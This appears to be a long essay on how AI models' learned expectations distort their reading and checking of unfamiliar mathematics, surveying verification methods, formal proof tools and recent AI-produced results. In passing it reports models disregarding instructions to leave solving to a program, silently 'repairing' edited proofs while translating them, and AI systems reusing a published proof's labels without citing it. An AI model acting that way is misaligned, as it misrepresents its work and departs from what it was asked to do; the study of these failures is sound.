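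Long mathematical texts built on unfamiliar definitions would be a harder test, but few studies of research mathematics include them. *LemmaBench*, for example, avoids them by design. The closest evidence comes from TaoBench, the exercises that use Terence Tao's own definitions. When Taylor and colleagues removed the supporting text from those exercises, scores fell only modestly. Most of the exercises that provers solved without this text needed no extra definitions, or only ones close to the standard library's. Taylor and colleagues conclude that provers do not reliably benefit from definitions in the prompt unless these resemble the provers' training material.

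However, a small drop is weak evidence that the provers were ignoring the text. They were already failing nearly all of the exercises that depended on it most, so their scores on those exercises could not fall much further.

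## What reduces interference

To help a model follow an unfamiliar text, a user can reword the prompt, make the model check its work in a fixed format, bring in other models, or give part of the job to a program that has no learned expectations. Each option leaves less to the model's judgement than the one before. Fine-tuning helped Llama 3 count letters, but it is only available to people who can retrain the model.

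### Warnings and neutral names

The simplest remedy is to warn the model against neglecting what the prompt says. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five small open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information, then tested them on the 149 altered puzzles. All five scored higher than they had without the warning, by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. Qwen rose from 49.7% to 56.4%, but the other four still got more than 60% of the puzzles wrong. The new prompts also set a strict answer format, so part of the gain may come from answers being easier to mark.

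Other warnings have had equally uneven effects. An instruction not to rely on prior knowledge helped Llama 3 count letters but hardly helped it decode shifted words. Qwen2.5 72B did worse on digit rotation when the prompt stated the rule. A ban on outside knowledge would also make little sense for research proofs, which depend on published theorems.

In a study of a different problem, withholding information from models worked better than warning them. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) asked models to translate problems, such as finding a time for a meeting, into programs that would solve them. The models were supposed to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of cases they did at least some of it in their written reasoning. Cautionary prompts reduced this by only about a quarter. The researchers then replaced the values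 in each problem, such as the times when people were free, with placeholders that the program filled in only when it ran. Without those values, the models lacked the information needed to solve the problems, and the unwanted solving fell by 97% with no loss of accuracy.

The nearest equivalent for interference is to replace a familiar name with a neutral one, as in the tests with meaningless letters and disguised puzzles. But familiar names also help a model search the literature, and removing them may not keep the model from recognising the problem, since GLM 5.2 and Nemotron recognised the Jacobian conjecture without its name. A mathematician could run the prompt several times with each kind of name and compare the answers.

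Restating a problem's conditions before starting is probably the most common advice, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. Some checking systems make the model restate them at every step.

### Checking one step at a time

Yifeng Sun's method in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* splits a proof into single deductions. For each one, the model must list the facts it takes from the proof, the theorems it takes from elsewhere, and any routine rules. For example, the usual proof that √2 is irrational includes the step "a² is even, so a is even." The proof supplies the facts that a is an integer and that a² is even. The outside theorem is that an integer with an even square is even. The model must prove that theorem or give a precise source, and explain why it applies.

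In symbols, a step with conclusion c is valid if

$$\Gamma\cup\Sigma\vdash_{T} c$$

where Γ contains the facts from the proof, Σ the outside theorems and T the routine rules. The symbol ⊢ means that the conclusion follows. This record is aimed at neglected conditions and unsupported premises. A model that applies a rule for finite shapes to an infinite one has to write the rule down next to the facts it is using.

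The method is also meant to prevent misplaced objections. The model may call a step flawed only if it can produce a "flaw witness", such as an exact false statement or an invalid inference. It then investigates the objection before rejecting the proof. A step that it can neither support nor refute stays open, and the system rejects the proof if five further attempts in a row make no progress.

Sun tested this on 21 AI-written proofs for First Proof questions. Experts had judged 11 of them sound and 10 flawed. All the versions in the table use GPT-5.4, and the figures are averages over three runs. To get credit for a flawed proof, a checker also had to find a step that was wrong.

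| Method | Sound proofs accepted, of 11 | Flawed proofs caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof at once | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Whole proof, with strict instructions | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| One sentence at a time, without the record | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Full method | 8.0 | 10.0 |

Most of the improvement came from reading one sentence at a time. With the record of facts and theorems added, the model caught one more flawed proof but wrongly rejected one more sound one, so the total stayed at 18 of 21 correct. That may suit someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting a wrong proof, but the unchanged total is weak support for the paper's claim that the constraints are indispensable. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 correctly when asked only to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, though Sun suspects that it had learned from First Proof material online.

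The three sound proofs that the full method rejected all relied on unstated conventions. In Question 7, for example, specialists assume that the group is linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. The general definition does not guarantee this, and the checker did not assume it. When Sun added the assumption and supplied a reference solution, the checker accepted the proof. Authors can prevent some of these mistaken rejections by stating their conventions.

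In the log of a successful run on the same proof, the checker marked a step as flawed because it seemed to contradict a published theorem. It then reread the source and found that the theorem concerned a construction based on the signature operator, while the proof used a different one, the symmetric signature. It withdrew the objection and later verified the step. Rereading the source corrected the mistake, but the mistake may have come from misreading the source and not from anything learned in training.

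### Rewriting the proof before checking it

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* has a model rewrite the whole proof as small modules before checking it. Each module states its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary mathematical language. The model then checks each module in a separate call that includes only that module, the assumptions it inherits and the results it uses. A final call identifies which objections are serious.

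One olympiad solution shows why this can help. An early result showed that a set S could not contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the non-zero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. This slip is easy to miss in a long proof, but the checker caught it in the rewritten version, where the early result stood next to the lemma.

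Rewriting a proof can itself cause interference, because the model may write down the argument it expects instead of the one it was given. The instructions therefore forbid the model to repair or strengthen the proof, and a further check compares each module with the original. Performance on 200 competition proofs fell slightly without that comparison. Without the final screening of objections, the method did worse than an ordinary checker that read the whole proof, apparently because checking modules in isolation produces many poor objections.

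For research proofs, the researchers added a step in which a model compares the assigned problem with the theorem the proof claims to establish, before examining the argument. This could catch an answer that solves a different problem, like the one in First Proof that replaced Lauren Williams's interpolation polynomials with ordinary ones. It is unclear how much this step helped, because the ordinary checker used for comparison had a similar one.

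The researchers tested both methods with GPT-5.5 on 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch, in which referees had identified 24 errors. A single run of the new method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for the ordinary checker, a difference of about three errors. Almost the same share of each method's objections matched a referee's, at 77% and 76%, so nearly a quarter were still false alarms. Only three of the 16 proofs were correct, too few to reliably estimate how often either method rejects correct proofs.

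### A second reader with the same training

In all these methods, one model may write the record, check it and judge the objections, but a second model can take over some of that work. In *ProofCouncil*, an author writes and revises a proof while a critic looks for errors, but both are GPT-5.5 Pro. A new critic takes over every three rounds, and the system returns a proof only if a critic with no memory of earlier versions accepts it. The author can also question a council of GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which answer independently, or send calculations to an agent with computer algebra software.

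Using a fresh critic helped on one First Proof problem, where a critic that had followed the revisions accepted seven different versions of the proof and fresh critics rejected all of them. The referees also found the final proof incomplete. But starting a new conversation clears only the context, so the new critic has the same prior. On another problem, a critic accepted a proof that relied on an unsupported technical claim. When the researchers later gave GPT-5.5 Pro the proof alone, it flagged the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It identified the gap as serious after seeing the human solution. On a third problem, the critic rejected every version of a proof that referees considered correct and in need of minor revisions at most.

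ProofCouncil also often spent round after round patching one flaw without getting closer to a solution. This is only rough evidence, since it comes from GPT-5.5 Pro's own review of the logs. An author that expects its approach to work may respond to each criticism with another version of the same step. Running several attempts in parallel might help, but one attempt already costs hundreds of dollars.

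A checker that misreads a problem the same way as the proof's author is unlikely to notice that the proof solves the wrong problem. An and colleagues therefore make the checker compare the assigned problem word by word with the claim that the proof establishes. A proof fails automatically if it changes a quantifier, adds an assumption or weakens the conclusion. The checker must also find each cited theorem in its source and confirm that its conditions hold.

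With GPT-5.5 as both prover and checker, this system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. That is encouraging, but 17 correct proofs in a row would still happen about 5% of the time if 16% of accepted proofs were wrong (0.84¹⁷ ≈ 0.05). An and colleagues don't report how many of the other 197 were correct. In their earliest attempts, a checker that used the same model as the prover often missed subtle flaws, even in a separate conversation. The later result suggests that detailed checks can partly correct this weakness, though the newer model may also have helped.

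Agreement between copies of a model is weaker evidence than it seems, because the copies can miss the same errors. Suppose each of three checkers misses 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss an error only 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). But if the three are copies of one model, and a shared expectation hides 15% of errors from every copy, at least 15% of errors will get through however many copies read the proof. Models from different companies should do better, but they are trained on much of the same mathematical writing, so their mistakes may not be independent either.

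*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that several separate AI reviews found no gaps in its arguments for two cases. The author then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write the paper's proofs in Lean, and the model found gaps in those arguments the next day. It repaired them and formalised almost the entire paper in eight days. The author concludes that informal agreement between AI systems "is not a certificate of correctness". The model may have been no less biased than the reviewers, but Lean does not accept incomplete arguments.

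### Computer algebra and formal proof

Exact tools are the best remedy for false calculations and invented counterexamples. The five models that rejected the Jacobian counterexample claimed that its determinant was not constant. These lines for SymPy, a free algebra library for the Python programming language, settle the question in seconds:

```python
from sympy import symbols, Matrix, expand

x, y, z = symbols("x y z")
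u = 1 + x*y
v = 4 + 3*x*y
F = Matrix([
    z*u**3 + u*v*y**2,
    y + 3*x*z*u**2 + 3*x*v*y**2,
    2*x - 3*y*x**2 - z*x**3,
])
print(expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()))   # -2
```

Expectations about the conjecture don't affect the program, and a reader can compare its formulas with the published ones. ProofCouncil's calculation agent helped in a similar way by finding counterexamples to several intermediate claims in the author's drafts. But a calculation settles only the claim that someone has turned into a calculation, and many proof steps concern infinitely many cases or objects that no program can list.

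A formal proof covers such steps too. Once Lean accepts it, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, regardless of any model's learned expectations. The main obstacles are missing libraries and the amount of work, but AI has made that work much more practical. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised recent research proofs found with AI help. One of them, which answers a 1980 question of Erdős and Graham about when certain infinite sums are irrational, took 8,513 lines of Lean.

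### When the formal version says something else

Lean checks the statement it receives, which may not be the one the mathematician had in mind. Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, proved the formal version of Erdős Problem 124 because that version was weaker than Erdős had intended. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), nobody noticed the error until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The formal version of Problem 480 required m ≠ 0 when it should have required n ≠ 0. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research problems written in Lean, has corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended mathematics.

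Sometimes the difficulty comes from the original wording. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an early formal proof that settled one reading of a vague problem, but it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that reading. Formal statements can be harder to get right than formal proofs. In *FormalTCS* (2026), a test based on research in theoretical computer science, 31% of theorem statements needed revision, compared with 15% of proofs.

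Learned expectations aren't needed to explain most of these mistakes, since anyone can mistype a variable. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) tested more specifically whether a model translating a proof writes what it expects instead of what is there. They made 2,637 small edits to theorems and proofs from two collections of mostly school-level and competition problems, then asked seven models to translate the edited versions into Lean. For example, if a proof went from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, an edit might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translation keeps the 16, so that Lean can expose the error. Other edits deleted the reason for a step, and a faithful translation leaves that gap open.

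All seven models often restored the original content, and they rarely followed edits within proofs from one of the two collections. Gui and colleagues attribute this to a bias acquired in training. This is plausible, particularly because four of the models are theorem provers, which learned to produce valid proofs rather than copy faulty ones. But a model could also get 14 by subtracting 3 from 17, without relying on memory or learned expectations. Either way, it failed to translate the text it was given.

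If the formal statement is right, a silently repaired proof still shows that the theorem is true, but not that the author's argument was sound, so it can't be used to grade that argument. The more serious danger for new mathematics is that a model might replace an unusual definition with the usual one, and Lean would then certify a theorem about the wrong object. The experiment didn't test research definitions, so it is unclear how often this happens.

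A model can also write its own answer into a formal program, and an exact solver then offers no protection if that answer is wrong. In the study by Amonkar and colleagues, 9% of the programs that ran took some or all of the answer from the model's written reasoning. Nineteen of them just printed a wrong answer. Of 84 programs that searched for a solution themselves after equally faulty reasoning, 32% found the right one.

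To catch mistranslations, someone who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses. Testing the definitions on small examples helps, and a surprisingly short proof of a hard problem is a reason to recheck the statement. *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs AI systems on its statements, partly because an unexpected solution can reveal a mistranslation.

### What to ask when an AI objects to new work

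A mathematician who receives an objection can use the same ideas without building a system. It helps to ask for three things, in this order:

1. The exact line. Have the model quote the sentence it disputes and list the definitions and earlier results that the sentence uses, then compare all of this with the manuscript. If the quotation is inaccurate or a definition has changed, the objection is to some other text.
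2. An explicit instance. Ask for a particular object that satisfies every stated assumption but makes the line false, and check the assumptions first. If the example breaks only an unwritten convention, the proof may be fine, but the convention should go into the paper.
3. A calculation that can be run. Ask for a short program that builds the object and tests the line with exact arithmetic. Copy the formulas from the manuscript, not from the model's reply, and run it outside the conversation.

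Some valid objections will not meet the last two requests. A lemma can be true even though its proof has a gap, and then no counterexample exists. In that case, the author should try to write out the disputed step in full, using only what the paper has already established. If that proves difficult, the model may well have found a real gap.

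## Does interference set a limit on new mathematics?

The errors described so far suggest an argument that language models cannot do new mathematics at all. It has three premises:

1. A model's mathematical ability comes from patterns in its training text.
2. New mathematics departs from those patterns.
3. When a problem departs from the patterns, the model falls back on what it has learned and gets the problem wrong.

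Models can produce new theorems, as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows, so interference does not always prevent them from doing so. It is more plausible that interference makes models fail more often the further a problem is from published work.

The premise about training is mostly right. Tao points out that AI tools owe their success to theories that people have built and rebuilt over centuries, because the tools are trained on the resulting texts. Reinforcement learning also rewards a model's own successful attempts, which need not resemble anything in those texts, but the attempts still start from what the model learned from them.

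The premise that new mathematics departs from familiar patterns could refer to the results or to the steps used to reach them. The product of two random 30-digit numbers has almost certainly never appeared in print, yet it can be computed by long multiplication. Similarly, a theorem can be new even if every step of its proof is of a familiar kind. The argument works only if new theorems need unfamiliar steps and models cannot take them.

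### Closeness to published work

Some of the best evidence for the weaker version comes from *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), which tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from university teams on ten unpublished problems. At least two expert referees read each solution. The systems tended to do best on problems that resembled results already in the literature.

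In Problem 2, the geometer Richard Schwartz asked a question analogous to one he had answered in print. Three systems solved it by translating his published proof, and two of them reused his labels without citing him. The fourth, a Princeton harness called Momus, applied his published theorem directly to maps that distort lengths, although it does not cover such maps. That looks like interference from the same familiar result that helped the other three systems.

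No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, a question in metric geometry from Larry Guth. ProofCouncil got furthest, but a referee wrote that its answer had some of the ideas in Guth's solution and lacked "the most novel idea". The interference argument predicts this omission. The other failures fit the argument less well. UCLA's harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts, which may be problem substitution. ChatGPT invented a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an older paper of Guth's. Momus wrote two inequalities whose sides grow at different rates when the shapes are enlarged, so neither can hold at every size. These last two failures look more like a lack of mathematical ability.

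Two other problems count against a simple link between closeness to existing work and success. The human proof for Problem 10 adapts an argument its author had already published for groups, yet no system produced an acceptable solution. In Problem 5, about the long-run behaviour of an equation with random noise, ProofCouncil found a correct proof that differed from the human one, using a published lemma in a new way and establishing a stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

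Ten problems are too few to establish a trend, and the selection process had already narrowed their range. Contributors tried their problems on several models beforehand, and the organisers dropped two candidates that turned out to follow quickly from published results.

### One model, several scores

ProofCouncil's main model in that batch was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which failed on Problem 5 when it worked alone. The third batch, tested in October 2026, shows the effect of a harness more clearly. Its ten problems had human proofs of up to 12 pages, compared with up to eight pages in the second batch, and wrong answers now lost marks. First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten was solved by at least one system. The table combines its results with the remaining scores from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) and the models listed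 in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

| System | Main models | Correct, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The top three systems all relied heavily on the same trained model, GPT-6 Astra, but solved nine, seven and four problems. Some of ProofCouncil's advantage may come from also using other companies' models, which have somewhat different priors. Even so, if training set a fixed limit, the scores should not differ this much when the main change is the software around the model. The improvement was expensive, with ProofCouncil's run costing $1,888 and Astra's $36.

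Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, made major errors in every answer. The reviewers considered the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra both learned from large amounts of existing text, so if learning from text prevented new mathematics, it should have stopped both models. The gap between their results suggests a difference in skill, although the companies may also have trained them on different mathematical material.

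The two batches contain different problems, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of progress. But the comparison suggests that a failure like the one on Problem 4 is a poor predictor of what models will be unable to do a few months later.

### Problems nobody had solved

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested models on questions with no known answer, whereas First Proof's contributors already knew the answers to theirs. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none.

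These scores are weak evidence of a limit specific to models, because the test contains only problems that people had also failed to solve. A mathematician given three days per problem would also expect to score zero. Proofs must also be written in Lean, so a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while rebuilding standard results missing from Lean's library.

Further attempts, some with larger budgets, raised Astra's total to five conjectures. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Another 56 conjectures remained open after two to five completed attempts each.

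One of the five proofs shows that a new result can be built from ordinary concepts. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. For example, when k is 3, the only tree is a path of two edges. If a graph has more than n/2 edges, two of them must share a point, and those two edges form the path.

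Astra's proof puts the n points in every possible order and counts the edges that join the first point to a later one. Each of the graph's m edges has two ends, and each end comes first in (n − 1)! of the orders, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!. An inductive argument, which is the harder part, shows that the total is at most (k − 2)n! if the graph does not contain the tree. Therefore

$$2m\,(n-1)!\le (k-2)\,n!\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\le\frac{(k-2)\,n}{2}$$

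A graph with more edges than this must contain the tree. Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard technique, but mathematicians had worked on this conjecture for decades without finding this use of it.

### Results that went against expectation

Interference should make models do worst where the truth contradicts what mathematicians have written, rather than on hard problems in general. Several recent results are relevant to this prediction.

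Two of Astra's five results went against Erdős's own expectations. One answers a question he asked in 1931 about sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved that it can fall below any such fraction.

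The other question is about colouring the points of a graph so that joined points have different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that an infinite graph could come arbitrarily close to needing only two colours and still require infinitely many. Astra proved that graphs sufficiently close to two-colourable never need more than three colours, and it succeeded in all six attempts.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which covered 372 open problems, includes similar cases. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes one. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007 whether a quantum computer can efficiently carry out any quantum operation with the help of a suitable black box. The answer is yes, though most specialists expected no.

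The release also contains a faster method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps and the new one about n^{9/4}. In November, OpenAI proved that 9/4 is the lowest possible exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2.

A model can therefore sometimes prove the opposite of a widespread belief. It is unclear how often this happens because most failures are unpublished, a reporting bias Tao warns about. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 amount to roughly 9%, and OpenAI describes only 63% of those as fully solved. If the other 3,600 or so were disproportionately problems with surprising answers, interference would be a plausible explanation, but nobody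 outside OpenAI can check this yet.

### What would count as more than recombination?

A common reply to such results is that models only rearrange what people have already found. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had found a group that is not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate it in a certain way. Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that specialists traced the key step to ideas in two papers from 2016 and 2019. Another result announced at the same time, on packing spheres in many dimensions, depended on an argument that OpenAI presented as new but that had appeared in a different 2016 paper.

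The missing credit is a serious fault, but it does not settle how original the proofs are. Andreas Thom, a co-author of both papers behind the result on groups, called it "creative and at the same time elementary".

If "recombination" means that every ingredient has a precedent, many human proofs are recombination too. Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer, who set Problem 9 in First Proof's second batch, describe their proof as a trick from Lentfer's doctoral research combined with an existing construction and a known family of polynomials. Three AI systems found correct answers that differed from theirs and from one another. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) jokingly suggests that most mathematicians, like AI, merely combine known ideas and write them up badly.

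The reply also undermines the argument it was meant to defend. If recombining known ideas is enough to settle questions that have been open for decades, new mathematics need not depart from familiar patterns in the way the argument requires.

A stricter standard would require a new kind of object. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, in the October release, seems to meet it. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation method is NP-hard, and so infeasible in practice for large cases. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read the paper on the night of its release. In messages that Aaronson published, she wrote that it introduces a "completely new bizarre code", where a code is a way of storing information with enough redundancy to test it. She said it was neither of the two codes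 that specialists would have expected. These were first impressions, and she found the paper almost unreadable.

Barrier results, which prove that a whole class of methods cannot settle a question, offer a firmer test. Gasarch gives the example of P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Methods that would still work if every program could consult the same black box cannot answer it. A proof that settles such a question must use something from outside the excluded class, although that could be another known method.

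Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games paper uses earlier work without explaining why impossibility results do not rule out that approach. Lean has checked the proof, so it must avoid those results somehow, but readers still have to work out how.

Introducing new concepts that other mathematicians take up would be a more ambitious goal, and here the evidence favours the sceptics. Jenne and colleagues counted the definitions that OpenAI's models introduced while working on 200 random conjectures, and 340 of the 410 responses contained none. A reviewing model classed about 60% of the counterexamples from the first two stages as ones that would be on a specialist's standard list. But the researchers did not rate human work on the same scales, and many good papers that settle a conjecture introduce no definitions either.

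Some of the most important results are too recent or too long to judge. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Valiant's conjecture on 23 November. The conjecture says that a certain algebraic formula is hard to compute, and researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis says that a function closely tied to the prime numbers has all its important zeros on one line. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof takes 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers reached more than 250,000 pages, according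 to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). The theorem is true, but nobody yet knows whether its proof contains a major new idea.

An earlier step towards it is easier to assess. OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that these zeros lie in a narrower band than anyone had shown before. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which is a form of recombination. But they also quote a number theorist who said that nobody had imagined getting this far without proving the Riemann hypothesis itself.

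### People get stuck on familiar methods too

Psychologists call fixation on a familiar method the Einstellung effect. In experiments published in 1942, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jars. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the largest jar, pouring off 21 once and then pouring off 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, he gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The practised method works:

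$$49-23-3-3=20$$

The shorter calculation 23 − 3 also gives 20. Many people who had done the earlier problems used the long method, while those who had not usually found the short one. In a later problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the long method gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42. Some of the people who had done the earlier problems failed to solve this one, although 28 − 3 gives 25.

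Comparing these two groups is close to an ideal test for interference, because they faced the same problem and differed mainly in what they had learned to expect.

Expertise does not remove the effect. In a 2008 study, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet tracked the eyes of strong chess players who had already spotted a familiar way to win. The players said they were searching for a quicker one, but they kept looking at the squares involved in the familiar one.

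The people behind Problem 7 in First Proof's second batch had spent about an hour proving that a certain family of shapes always has one property. They then spent two or three hours trying to adapt the proof to a stronger property. When they looked for a counterexample instead, they found one immediately. All four AI systems also found counterexamples, so none of them ended up defending the expected pattern on this problem.

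Fixation therefore does not imply a limit on new mathematics, since people who are prone to it produced the mathematics that models learn from. Human mathematicians do have the advantage of differing in training and habits, so one may see what another has missed. Copies of a model share a prior, but they do not always take the same approach. In the test by Adamczewski and Bloom, Astra proved one conjecture about prime factors four times, apparently using three distinct arguments.

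### Finding a proof and judging a theory

A model that is looking for a proof can afford to be wrong most of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that interference spoils 90% of its attempts at a problem. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx0.88$$

When a model attempts a proof several times, one success is enough, because Lean can identify it. Astra proved the conjecture of Erdős and Sós in only one of three attempts. Repetition does not help if the model's expectations cause every attempt to fail. This may or may not have happened with the 56 conjectures that stayed open.

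Now suppose a mathematician asks the same model whether a new theory is sound, and the model wrongly rejects it in 90% of readings. Out of 20 readings, about 18 will be rejections, and the votes alone don't show which readings were right. A majority vote will almost certainly give the wrong answer, even though the same rate of interference does little harm in the search for a proof.

None of the tests in this section measures the second task. Some of the systems do judge their own work. In First Proof's third batch, for example, Siege withheld answers to five problems, and three of the five it submitted were correct. But a model checking its own draft usually works with definitions it already knows. A new theory by someone else may use unfamiliar definitions throughout, and specialised provers handled unfamiliar definitions badly in the exercises from Tao's textbook.

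Even a formal proof would leave open whether the definitions capture the intended idea and whether the theory is worth developing. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions and frameworks.

People are struggling to keep up with the checking. Mohammed Abouzaid told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that a main finding of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". If mathematicians hand more of the checking to models, it will matter more when models wrongly reject correct solutions. We can't estimate how often a model does this from its record of solving problems.
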